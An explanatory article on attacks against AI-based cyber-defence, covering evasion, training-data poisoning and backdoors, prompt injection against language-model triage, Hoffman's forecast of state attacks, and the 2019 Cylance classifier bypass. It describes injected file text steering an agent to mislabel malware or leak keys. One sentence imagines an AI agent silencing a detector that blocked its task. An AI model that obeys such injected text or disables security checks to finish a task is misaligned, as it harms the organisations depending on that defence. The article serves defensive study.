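# Attacks on AI-based cyber-defence: methods, motives and how motives are inferred

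## AI-based cyber-defence and the aims of those who attack it

AI-based cyber-defence is security software that uses a trained model to detect, analyse, rank or respond to attacks. Older antivirus products relied mainly on signatures, which are fingerprints of malicious files that analysts had already found, so new malware could pass until somebody wrote a signature for it. A trained model instead learns a statistical rule from large numbers of harmless and malicious files, and the rule also covers files nobody has examined. It catches malware that signatures miss, but it also fails in ways its makers did not foresee, and attackers look for those failures.

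Cyber-defence software uses models in several ways. A classifier assigns an input, such as a file, to a class, such as malicious or harmless. Anomaly detection builds a profile of an organisation's normal logins and network traffic and raises an alert when activity departs from it. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software uses both methods to watch computers and servers for signs of attack. It can block a program or isolate a machine, sometimes before a person has looked. Alerts go to the organisation's security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that handle them. Many SOCs now use language models for AI triage, a first judgement of a file, alert or log. Software companies also use AI agents to review changes to program code for flaws and malicious additions. These agents are language models that can take actions, such as running commands, in pursuit of a task.

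Estimates of how many organisations use such tools vary considerably. Two come from surveys by the SANS Institute, a training organisation. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of 444 people working in security operations use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have given them a defined place in the workflow of their security operations centre (SOC). *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), based on answers from 536 practitioners, put active use of AI in cybersecurity at 78%, up from 50% a year earlier. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 77% of organisations use AI for cybersecurity, most commonly to detect phishing. ISC2 (2025), a membership body for security professionals, found a much lower rate in July 2025, when only 30% of 436 professionals were using AI security tools. Use was lowest in financial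 services (21%) and the public sector (16%).

The World Economic Forum published its figure only six months after ISC2's, so growth alone can hardly explain the gap, and differences in wording probably explain much of it. A respondent who pastes logs into a chatbot can truthfully report using AI for security, and Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT were the tools Bromiley's respondents named most often. Only 27% described their deployment as mature production, and 7% let AI operate with very little oversight. Roughly four in five is a fair estimate for contact with AI in security work, but a much smaller share depends on it.

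### One file, from arrival to verdict

Suppose an employee opens an email attachment that looks like an invoice but is a program. The EDR software on the laptop compares the file with a list of known files and finds no match. It then extracts features, which are measurable properties such as the file's size, the system functions it calls and how random its bytes look. The classifier turns these features into a score, s, between 0 and 1, and the software blocks the file if s reaches a threshold, t.

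The vendor has to choose the threshold t. A lower threshold stops more malware but produces more false positives, which are harmless files or events that a defence labels malicious. If the classifier checks a million harmless files in a day, an error rate of one in a thousand produces a thousand false positives.

In this example the score is just below t, so the software sends a copy of the file to a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs it and records its behaviour. A language model receives the record, any readable text inside the file, and the vendor's instruction to summarise what the file does and recommend a label. An analyst in the SOC reads the summary and either closes the alert or isolates the laptop. Some products respond without an analyst; 39% of Bromiley's respondents use AI for automated incident response. Months later the vendor may add the file and its label to the training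 data for the next version of the classifier.

An attacker can interfere at almost every step, starting with the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on AI, published as AI 100-2, points out that attackers can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms, which defenders use to share samples. Antivirus signatures or some other outside process may then label the files, but the attacker has chosen their contents. The model's input is even easier to reach, because the attacker wrote the file. The language model reads text from that file alongside the vendor's instructions, so the attacker can try to add instructions too.

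Attackers can use more conventional methods against the software around the model. Malware can check whether it is running in a sandbox and stay idle if it is. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to stop the EDR service or add a folder to the list it skips, and then even a good classifier doesn't help.

An attack on a vendor can affect many organisations, because the vendor trains the model, sends updates to every customer and holds data from their machines. It also sells the same model to many customers, and 38% of respondents in Crowley's survey use vendors' AI tools without customising them. An attacker who obtains one copy can therefore practise against the defences of many organisations.

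The analyst who reads the AI's verdict can also make mistakes. An analyst who has dismissed many false alarms may dismiss a real one, and an analyst who has come to rely on the AI's summaries may accept a wrong summary. Crowley regards this over-reliance as the biggest AI risk in a SOC, ahead of bad tools.

### Evasion, poisoning and prompt injection

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained defence misclassifies it. The attacker starts with a file x for which s(x) ≥ t and looks for a file x′ that does the same thing when it runs but has s(x′) < t. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which changes lower the score fastest. Other attackers can submit variants and observe the results, or train a substitute model, find files that evade it, and hope they also evade the original. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-based techniques typically need fewer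 than 1,000 attempts. Malware is harder to disguise than a photograph, though, because the altered program still has to work. Real attackers may also use simpler, non-mathematical methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 evasive pages among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

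Poisoning means corrupting the data from which a defence learns. The attacker leaves the malicious file as it is and changes the rule that produces the score. Crude poisoning lowers overall accuracy, which the vendor can usually see in its own performance figures. In a subtler form, called a backdoor, the attacker plants a pattern in training files so that the finished model labels any later file containing the pattern as harmless. Researchers have built such backdoors into classifiers for Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps. To use a backdoor, the attacker needs access to both the training data and the input.

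Prompt injection places text in material that a language model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues call it indirect when a third party plants the text in a document, web page or other resource instead of typing it into the system. In the false invoice case, the injected text might be a sentence among the program's text strings. Malware triage is an awkward use for a language model because the model reads material from attackers all day, whereas an office assistant encounters hostile text only occasionally.

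The weakness comes from how language models process text, not only from careless programming. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation. The software joins the vendor's instructions and the file's text into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model calculates which token is likely to come next, given everything before it.

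*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) compares the mixing of data and instructions in language models to the old telephone network, where voices and control signals shared a line and a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. The telephone industry fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel, but a language model has no separate channel for instructions.

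Developers can put markers around the untrusted text, train the model to prioritize the vendor's instructions, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures make a successful injection less likely but do not rule it out. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Ordinary code should therefore limit what the model can do, so that a successful injection does little damage.

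### Integrity and availability

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by the property of the system they violate. An integrity attack makes the system perform against its purpose and produce the output the attacker wants. An availability attack denies other users timely and reliable access to the system's service. The taxonomy also includes privacy attacks, which extract information about a model or its training data, and, for generative models, misuse. Integrity and availability attacks matter most for cyber-defence, and the same method can be used for either.

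| Method | As an attack on integrity | As an attack on availability |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A malicious file receives a harmless label | The taxonomy lists none |
| Poisoning | Chosen files, or files with a planted pattern, pass | Accuracy falls so far that the defence becomes useless |
| Prompt injection | The model describes a malicious file as harmless | The model stalls, returns nothing or stops using one of its tools |

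A refusal occurs when a model declines a request because a safety rule or filter is triggered. A refusal provoked by an attacker belongs in the right-hand column, because the security operations centre (SOC) asked for a verdict on a file and did not get one.

False positives are harder to place in this scheme. Vassilev and colleagues class the deliberate production of false alarms by poisoning under availability, although every false alarm is a wrong answer and so might seem to be a failure of integrity. In their example, researchers fed a spam filter with spam messages that contained long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to flag so much legitimate mail that it was unusable, even though it still ran and still caught spam. An attacker can therefore take a defence out of service without stopping it, provided that its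 users give up on it.

The taxonomy does not cover conventional attacks on the surrounding platform, such as stopping the EDR service, which fall under older cybersecurity taxonomies. It also describes what happens to a system and has no category for what customers conclude after an attack.

### Objective and motive

An intruder's objective is the effect they try to bring about, such as silencing a detector, and their motive is the reason they want that effect. A spy may silence a detector to read a ministry's email, and a criminal may do it to encrypt a hospital's files for ransom. An AI agent may do it because the detector blocked its assigned task. The traces on the machine could be identical in all three cases.

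Investigators can often identify an intruder's objective from technical evidence, because commands and altered files have a recognisable function. To infer a motive, they have to consider other evidence, such as the choice of victim, what the intruder took or left alone, who stood to gain, and any messages or plans that come to light. They also rely on attribution, the judgement of who carried out or ordered an intrusion. If analysts attribute an intrusion to a state-linked actor (a group they judge to work for, or in line with, a government), they tend to presume espionage or sabotage. They also reason in the other direction, concluding that a government was responsible because the target was of interest to it. Either inference can be reasonable, but an account that relies on both without independent evidence is circular.

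It is also a mistake to infer an attacker's objective directly from the result. A defence may fail during an attack because the attacker targeted it, because the attacker did something else that happened to break it, or because it would have failed anyway.

### Five objectives and the evidence for each

The most modest aim is to evade the defence once. Evidence of this aim would be a change made only to the malicious file, such as padding that lowers the classifier's score and serves no other purpose, while the defence still works normally on everything else. An intruder with this aim keeps the bypass secret, because it loses its value when the vendor learns of it and because the intruder benefits if the customer still trusts the product.

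An attacker who switches off the defence leaves a gap in the records. For example, a laptop may stop sending security data while still responding on the network, or the EDR service may end without an administrator's order. If the defence uses a language model, investigators would look for timeouts, empty answers or refusals that follow one particular kind of file. Timing helps distinguish sabotage from malfunction. If somebody starts copying out files minutes after the defence stops working, an accident is unlikely. Without such activity, an accident remains a plausible explanation, because a vendor's faulty update can crash machines with no attacker involved, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024.

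Attackers have to probe a defence repeatedly to learn how it works, and a vendor can notice the repetition. It might see hundreds of nearly identical files arrive from one account, each with a small difference, or discover that a customer is a front company. Theft of detection rules or model files would also suggest that someone is trying to learn how the defence works. Similarly, David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine a prompt injection, and their early failures may reveal them. However, probing is weak evidence of any further aim, because it is normally preparation and is consistent with every other objective on this list. Security researchers and competitors also probe products.

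Some attackers target the defence to gain access to the organisation's systems. Security software runs with high privileges on most of an organisation's machines, and an AI agent may hold passwords or access keys of its own. The wording of injected text is a good clue to the attacker's aim. An attacker seeking access would instruct the agent to run a command or send a key to an outside address, whereas one seeking to evade detection would ask it to classify something as harmless. In ordinary logs, the sign of an attacker seeking access would be hostile commands running under the security product's own identity. An intruder at a security vendor who goes to the update system probably wants to reach the vendor's customers, while one who copies detection rules more likely wants to evade those rules.

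The remaining objective is to make the defence unreliable, so that people stop trusting or buying it. The attacker needs errors that other people notice, so they would cause false alarms about harmless, widely used files at many customers, and perhaps make sure the press hears of it. Because these steps don't help an intrusion, they are the best circumstantial evidence of this motive. A spy with a working bypass has good reason to leave the product's reputation alone, so an attacker who spends effort and gives up secrecy to embarrass the product probably intends to damage its reputation. Internal messages or a witness to the planning would be stronger evidence. Lost sales would be weak evidence, since they show that trust fell but not whether anyone set out to lower it.

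Attacks with this aim are also the hardest to tell apart from ordinary failure. In Bromiley's survey, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in AI threat detection and response, with false positives among the main complaints, and two-thirds said that AI guidance had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. Only 17% track the false-positive rate as a formal measure, so at most organisations a patient campaign to raise it by a few per cent would look like the faults of a mediocre product. The World Economic Forum found that uncertainty about risk was holding back 39% of organisations from adopting AI for cybersecurity, which can be explained without sabotage.

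## The 2021 forecast that states would attack machine-learning defences

In *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (2021), Wyatt Hoffman predicted that states would attack one another's AI-based defences, and that some attackers would do so to destroy the defenders' confidence in them. Hoffman wrote the paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and calls the forecast "necessarily speculative". It describes a possible worst case. Hoffman had no example of a state attacking a machine-learning defence, and instead used laboratory findings about the flaws of machine learning to consider how rival governments would behave if their security came to depend on systems with those flaws. Most of the paper is about the risk of conflict between states, and the prediction about trust takes up little more than a paragraph.

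### The cybersecurity dilemma

The argument builds on the "security dilemma", an idea that John Herz and Robert Jervis developed in international relations between the 1950s and the 1970s. When a state arms itself to feel safer, its neighbour cannot be sure the weapons are for defence, so it arms too. Both end up less safe, although neither wanted a fight. Buchanan (2017) applied this to hacking in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. Two states that distrust each other but mean no harm will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems.

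*Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018) debates the book, includes a reply from Buchanan, and sets out the book's reasoning in some detail. Breaking into a well-guarded network takes long preparation, so a state that might want to attack one someday has to get in well beforehand. States also break into networks to defend themselves, because the surest way to learn what tools a rival has is to look inside the rival's network. A network owner who discovers an intruder therefore can't easily tell whether the aim is spying or sabotage. The access that lets a spy copy files would also let a saboteur delete them, and the difference lies mostly in what the intruder intends.

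Jon Lindsay, one of the reviewers, accepted that states have these incentives but doubted that they lead to escalation. In war games run by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, American officials and officers avoided cyber operations early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because conventional weapons seemed more effective. An intruder who is collecting good intelligence also has a reason to avoid sabotage, which would reveal the access. Another reviewer, Rebecca Slayton, objected that states mostly intrude for reasons other than their own cybersecurity. The United States and Israel, for example, entered the network of Iran's enrichment plant to delay a nuclear weapon. Slayton added that officials who want bigger budgets and companies that sell security both stand to gain from alarm.

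Buchanan replied that the dilemma can arise whenever leaders believe they are in danger, even wrongly. In 1998 senior American officials feared that a series of intrusions into military computers, known as Solar Sunrise, was the prelude to an attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers. The intruders were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old doing it for fun. The episode is good evidence that governments misread motives, but much weaker evidence that such mistakes lead to war. Buchanan conceded that, as of 2018, no state had answered a cyberattack with a military strike.

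### Why a learned defence would attract intruders

Hoffman adds a reason for intrusion that is specific to machine learning, which is that a model's flaws are hard to fix. A programmer can usually fix a security flaw in ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines and sending out a patch. A learned model's mistakes come from the statistical rule it has learned rather than from particular lines of code, so the developer has to retrain it on examples of the attack, and closing one gap can open another. Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot compared the existing remedies to a game of whack-a-mole. Florian Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 defences that had appeared to withstand attackers who adapt. Hoffman leaves open whether this difficulty is permanent or exists because the field is young.

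A high detection rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Hoffman cites a calculation by Sven Krasser, chief scientist at CrowdStrike, about a detector that catches 99% of attacks. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The calculation illustrates the problem even though real attempts are not independent and a vendor may notice the first few dozen.

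An attacker can buy a commercial defence product and practise against it, but a state can't do this with a defence that a rival has built for its own military. Probing the live system may alert the rival, and building a substitute model to practise on helps only if it closely resembles the original. Breaking into the network where the developers train the model and stealing the training data or the model itself is much more reliable. With a full copy of the model, the state can find a file that evades detection through a fairly routine search.

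The attacker could also create a flaw rather than find one. In one experiment Hoffman describes, researchers altered 1% of a malware classifier's training data, and the trained model labelled malicious files carrying their chosen mark as safe 97% of the time. A state could plant such a backdoor through a contractor or an open-source project, but it would have to do so before the defence went into service, perhaps years before it needed the backdoor.

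Defenders also have reasons to break into a rival's network. No developer can train a model against every possible attack, but an intrusion shows which ones the rival is preparing and so helps the defender choose which to train against. It may also make retraining unnecessary, because a defender who finds the rival's malware can write an ordinary signature for it and distribute that to thousands of organisations at once. For this purpose, US Cyber Command already publishes malware it has discovered abroad. Hoffman also suggests that a state might copy a foreign defensive model to improve its own.

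Suppose a government finds that someone has been inside the network where it trains its malware classifier. The intruder may have wanted to defeat the classifier, copy it for their own defence, or find something else. In Buchanan's dilemma, the victim can reduce the danger by removing the intruder. That does not help much here, because the intruder may have taken a copy of the model and could continue studying it. The government might have no quick way to find out whether anyone had discovered a fatal flaw.

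Hoffman expects this uncertainty to do the most harm in a crisis. An evasion built for one version of a model may stop working when developers retrain the model, so a state that has such an evasion would be tempted to use it before then. If the other side discovered a flaw it could not quickly fix, it might consider striking first. Lindsay's objection to Buchanan applies equally here. Each of these steps is possible, but the argument does not establish how often governments would take them.

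### The two assumptions

Hoffman assumes that machine learning could provide sophisticated, automated defence at scale, at least for powers such as the United States and China. He also assumes that researchers' findings about attacks on machine learning will still apply to the methods in use. He does not estimate how likely either assumption is to hold.

Automated defence has arrived, though unevenly and with different technology from what Hoffman had in mind. He was thinking of agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulated environment) that would rearrange a network and lay decoys during an attack. The products that spread were classifiers and, later, language models. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) calls learned detection indispensable. By 2018, up to 94% of the malicious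 programs that defenders discovered could change their own code, which defeats detection by simple signatures.

Language models were slower to find uses in cyber-defence. Withers quotes a senior Pentagon security official who said in March 2024 that he had looked for uses of AI in cybersecurity and was not seeing many. That July, a pilot study by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency found that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools for finding vulnerabilities, and that the gain was sometimes negligible. Bromiley's 2026 survey found that automated response was common, though few organisations left it largely unsupervised. Hoffman's assumption is therefore much safer than it was in 2021 as a claim about what the technology can do. But organisations have been slower to give the technology authority to act, and surveys of ordinary companies are weak evidence about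 the military networks that matter most to his argument.

The assumption about attacks has held up even better. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, another CSET study, Lohn (2025) observes that more capable models have historically been harder to secure, because larger inputs and more internal computation give an attacker more to exploit. Language models have also made prompt injection possible, which Hoffman did not discuss.

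However, prompt injection weakens the inference that a flawed model would lead attackers to intrude early. Hoffman's attacker has to break in because the defence is hidden, a condition he mentions but does not list among his assumptions. An attacker who wants to inject a prompt only needs to get a file to the model, and can often rehearse on a commercial model that anyone can rent. Many organisations use vendors' AI tools unmodified, and an attacker can do much of the preparation against them without entering their networks. A hidden defence remains plausible for an intelligence agency that trains its own models and shows them to nobody.

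Hoffman considers two futures in which the incentives would change. If researchers learn to make models robust, defenders lose their special reason to intrude, but attackers have even more reason to sabotage a model during development. If models stay easy to fool, attackers can wait until they need to strike, while defenders feel pressure to look inside their rivals' networks. Both sides have a strong reason to break in early only between these extremes, when a defence is too good to beat from outside but too brittle for its owner to rely on.

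### Four ways of attacking learned defences

Hoffman predicts four ways states might adapt to machine-learning defences. One is to compromise the supply chain. Developers often start from a model that someone else has trained and adapt it, and a backdoor in the original can survive the adaptation. A single intrusion might then give access to many targets, including civilian ones, and another attacker might find the same backdoor. Russia's compromise of Orion, a network-management product from the company SolarWinds, came to light only weeks before Hoffman published. It showed that a state would attack a supply chain in this way, though the target was ordinary software and not a learned model. The potential reach of such an attack has probably grown since. Lohn warns that if a few AI systems defend everyone, a weakness in one of them could expose many organisations at once.

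Hoffman also imagines a state poisoning training data by flooding a shared malware repository with tainted samples, which would worsen every product trained on it. This is cruder than a backdoor and needs less access. It could also harm the state's own companies, which may train their products on the same samples, so it would suit a government that cares little about collateral damage.

Attackers can evade the defence by making their malware more autonomous. Intruders usually direct malware from a distant server, and defenders often detect them from the traffic this creates. Withers recounts that defenders exposed the extent of the SolarWinds breach by identifying that traffic and eventually redirecting it. Malware that made its own decisions would need to communicate less. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, needed very little contact, but only after years of intelligence work on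 the exact equipment it would encounter. In September 2025 Withers still considered an AI able to carry out a whole attack by itself "speculative", but an espionage campaign run largely by AI that same month made this judgement out of date. Lohn points out that AI running inside the victim's network is limited to the memory and computing power it can use without being noticed, unless it sends its questions to a larger model outside, which creates traffic again.

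The remaining prediction is that attackers will target defenders' trust in their own systems. Hoffman suggests an attacker may not need to break a defence if they can make its owners doubt it, for instance by causing it to label legitimate files as malware. He does not say why a state would prefer this to getting past the defence, but the way a classifier works suggests a reason.

An evasion gets one malicious file below the threshold at which the classifier blocks, and it works until the vendor sees the file and retrains. If an attacker instead causes a run of false alarms, and customer complaints lead the vendor to raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, every malicious file that scores between those two numbers will run, including other attackers' files and files not yet written. Some customers may also exempt whole folders from scanning or turn off automatic blocking. Defenders who weaken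 their own system in this way will be reluctant to undo the change, because they see it as having solved a problem.

Causing false alarms has other advantages for a state that expects to attack many networks over many years. The attacker can use any harmless file that many customers have, and does not need to disguise malware while keeping it working. It can also easily pass the campaign off as ordinary error. If AI products in general gain a reputation for false alarms, a rival country may also adopt them more slowly.

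However, a false alarm does not give an attacker access to a network. Customers may switch to a competing AI product that works better, and any resulting weakness helps every criminal as much as the state responsible. Evasion remains the better choice for spying on a single target. Hoffman's only example is a 2015 allegation that the antivirus company Kaspersky had caused false positives in its competitors' products. The example is inconclusive because, even if the allegation is true, it describes a commercial dispute rather than a state attack.

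When a defence responds automatically, a false alarm can do damage directly. Withers compares the danger to an autoimmune disease, in which the body's defences attack the body. An attacker can cause an outage without destructive malware by making the defence cut off part of a network or withdraw the access rights of the people who run it. Lohn makes much the same point about defensive agents that can stop programs and wipe machines. The more authority an organisation gives its AI, the more useful an induced mistake is to an attacker. The attacker's motive also becomes harder to infer, because the same attack would cause both an outage and a loss of confidence in the product.

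### Faster attacks and unclear intent

Neither Lohn nor Withers expects AI simply to favour one side. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims by other scholars about the nature of cyber conflict, then considered how AI might affect each. He identified 44 possible effects, many of which act in opposite directions, and concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

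Withers thinks AI has helped defenders on balance, but this could change. The strongest models are becoming expensive to run, and a defender has to pay to protect everything while an attacker can concentrate on one part. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable AI, whereas a defender whose AI makes a bad mistake may shut down its own business. Withers worries most about AI automating entire attacks. A sophisticated operation has often taken months of preparation and thousands of hours of work, and AI could remove most of that delay.

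Hoffman expected AI defences to push attackers into networks earlier, but Lohn's analysis suggests the opposite. If AI lets attackers get in and cause damage within hours or days, they have less need to plant anything in advance and, in a crisis, less pressure to use a capability before it expires. Withers also expects preparation times to shrink but is more alarmed, because quick and dependable cyberattacks would make a surprise military strike more attractive and might leave people too little time to de-escalate. The disagreement depends partly on which step of an attack is slow. AI can speed up the search for a weakness in a system the attacker can already reach, but it cannot so easily supply a copy of a secret model on an isolated network, so Hoffman's reasoning still holds for that kind of target.

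States do enter networks early. Withers describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that moved through the networks of American critical infrastructure, harvesting credentials. American intelligence agencies judge that Chinese state hackers are positioning themselves there for disruptive attacks in a future conflict. Since 2018 US Cyber Command has had a declared policy of keeping a persistent presence inside adversaries' networks to stop attacks before they begin. These practices fit Buchanan's dilemma well, but they are poor evidence for what Hoffman added to it, because none of them depends on the target's use of machine learning. The attempts on the security company SentinelOne in 2024 and 2025 are a closer test of Hoffman's addition.

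All three authors agree that intent is hard to read from an intrusion. Withers gives Buchanan's reason, that an intrusion may be defensive. Lohn adds that the attacker may not have decided between espionage and sabotage, preferring to keep both options open. In that case, an investigator may be looking for a more definite motive than the state had.

Lohn sees one way AI could help. If defenders capture an AI agent that an attacker has left in their network, they may be able to question it, or run it in a sandbox to see what would make it start doing damage. Defenders can study conventional malware to learn what it is able to do, but they might also learn from an agent what it would choose to do. The method works better after an attack than before one, because the attacker can usually update a harmless agent with different instructions.

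AI could also make attribution harder. When Russian and Chinese operators use the same model to write their code, the code no longer helps to tell them apart, and either could ask the model to imitate the other's style. Lohn lists the clues that would remain, including who owns the servers, intercepted communications between commanders, and motive. A captured AI agent would be of limited use for establishing motive. Its behaviour might show what it had been set up to do, but it would not reveal its operators' intentions if they could change its instructions at any time.

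## The Cylance bypass of 2019 and evasion of malware classifiers since

In July 2019, researchers Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, published a way to make CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a classifier, accept most malicious programs as harmless. They needed only an ordinary copy of the product, whereas Hoffman had expected states to break into networks to steal hidden models. BlackBerry, the former phone maker, had bought the product's developer, Cylance, for $1.4 billion in late 2018, according to NYU's *BlackBerry's acquisition of Cylance raises eyebrows in the security community* (2018). Ashkenazy says in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, bypass and write-up together took about a week.

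Cylance's software scored each program from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). Skylight Cyber's researchers reported in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) that a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords, scored −852. When they added text from the main program of a popular online game, the score rose to +999. The text did nothing when the file ran, so Mimikatz worked as before.

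The researchers then tried the ten most common malware families of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security, and all ten passed. Of 384 malicious files from online collections, 340 (88.54%) passed. The researchers also ran altered files on virtual machines with Cylance installed, and no other part of the product stopped the files.

### The vendor's reply and its fix

BlackBerry (2019) replied three days later that this was "not a universal bypass", only a technique that defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The company's internal tests found a 50% success rate, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice from the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that coordinates reports of security flaws. The center thought the difference hardly mattered, because the attack would take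 little effort at either rate and an unskilled attacker could disguise malware without rewriting it.

BlackBerry added tampering checks to the software that extracts features from a file, altered the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Customers received the fix automatically. BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to attack the new version with the same technique and some others. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), dated 6 September, reported that the product had caught every variation. A day later Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition and that they had been unable to check the business one. Both statements can be true, since SE Labs tested the business product, but that would mean home users were still exposed seven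 weeks after the bypass was published.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the particular text Skylight had used from working and to make similar tricks more laborious, but it did not expect an easy solution to the general problem. It judged that attackers could almost certainly still evade the classifier by manipulating the remaining features. In 2019 it inferred this from attacks on image recognition, and it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make such attacks harder.

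### A scoring model with invented numbers

Cylance's model was a neural network that combined about 7,000 features, but a much simpler model has the same weakness. Suppose a classifier looks for n features and adds up a score:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the file has feature i and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the weight the classifier learned for that feature. Suspicious features have positive weights and reassuring ones have negative weights. The software blocks a file when S is 6 or more. (Cylance's scale ran the other way, with low scores for malware.)

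A new online game has an anti-cheating component that reads other programs' memory, which adds 5 points to its score, and encrypted code, which adds 3. The antivirus blocks the game because it scores 8, and thousands of players complain. The vendor adds the game to the training data with the label "harmless" and retrains the model. Training can correct the score by putting a small negative weight on each of twenty phrases that occur in the game. No malware in the training data contains those phrases, so the change doesn't reduce detection of that malware. Lowering the weight on reading memory instead would let real password stealers through.

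| File | Suspicious features | Phrases from the game | S | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game, before retraining | 5 + 3 | 20 × 0 | 8 | Malicious (a false positive) |
| Game, after retraining | 5 + 3 | 20 × −0.25 | 3 | Harmless |
| Password stealer, unsigned (+2) | 5 + 3 + 2 | none | 10 | Malicious |
| The same, with the phrases added | 5 + 3 + 2 | 20 × −0.25 | 5 | Harmless (wrong) |

In the last row, the attacker has added phrases to the password stealer without removing anything. It still reads memory, contains encrypted code and lacks a publisher's signature. The classifier counts all of this against it, but the added phrases outweigh it. On the vendor's own test files, the retrained model looks better than the old one because it catches the same malware and no longer blocks the game.

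Something like this probably happened at Cylance. Its product also had a list of a few dozen kinds of program, including the game, that it would accept or reject regardless of the main model's score. The researchers guessed that the vendor had later retrained the main model to recognise those programs, which would have biased it towards their text. SC Media also traced the bias to an exemption for the game, made perhaps to avoid false positives. BlackBerry did not mention the game in its reply, so this explanation is unconfirmed, though the researchers used it to find text that worked. Martijn Grooten, editor of the testing organisation Virus Bulletin, was unsurprised. "This is how AI works," he said in a press report that the AI Incident Database preserves.

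### Accuracy and robustness

The vendor in the example might limit the credit a file can earn from its text to 2 points. The software then blocks the disguised password stealer, which scores 8, but also blocks the game, which scores 6. The limit makes the classifier harder to deceive but less accurate on files nobody has tampered with.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) calls this the accuracy–robustness trade-off and uses an attack just like Skylight's as an example. Accuracy is how often a model is right about ordinary inputs, and robustness is how well it holds up when someone tries to fool it. Hoffman illustrates the trade-off with an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. An attacker can fool this classifier by adding snow to a picture. Training it to ignore snow prevents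 the attack but removes a useful clue, so it will mistake more huskies for wolves.

In many applications a developer can decide that deliberate attacks are unlikely and choose accuracy over resistance to them, but attackers produce everything a security company wants to detect, so it has to choose which attackers to guard against. Hoffman gives the example of a model that looks for malware communicating with its operators. Training it on disguised traffic may make it worse at spotting undisguised traffic.

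The vendor also makes this choice for all its customers. If it retrains its model to stop false positives on home computers, it may create a vulnerability on a government network where no one has ever installed a game. The government might gladly accept a few false alarms to remove that vulnerability, but the vendor sets the model's weights.

Hoffman writes that researchers have observed the trade-off in several settings and some suspect it is fundamental, but that few had studied it in cybersecurity and newer training methods lose less accuracy. A vendor can also avoid part of the trade-off by not relying on one model for everything. In the example, the software could recognise the game by its publisher's signature and give no credit for its text, so the game would pass but the disguised malware would not. Cylance's list of exceptions was harder to abuse than its model. Ashkenazy and Zini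 considered making malware resemble a listed program but gave up because a match depended on thousands of features, some very hard to change.

Hoffman recommends such layers, including a sandbox, and notes that many attacks that succeed against a classifier in the laboratory break the malware or run into another defence. This is a fair objection to much of the academic work, but not to Skylight's, whose altered files ran on protected machines. Cylance's product was an ensemble of models, but using several models is less of a safeguard if they have all learned the same bad rule.

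### Defences that make evasion harder

The most direct remedy is a monotonic classifier, in which adding harmless features to a file can't lower its maliciousness score, though adding suspicious ones can raise it. Microsoft's antivirus service was already using three such models alongside other kinds when Hoffman wrote.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove when this works. Suppose the attacker can turn program P into program P′, and let φ(P) be the list of P's features. If none of the attacker's changes can reduce any feature, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′). If the score f also never falls when a feature rises, then f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)), so a file above the threshold stays above it however much the attacker adds. They also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one by processing its features differently.

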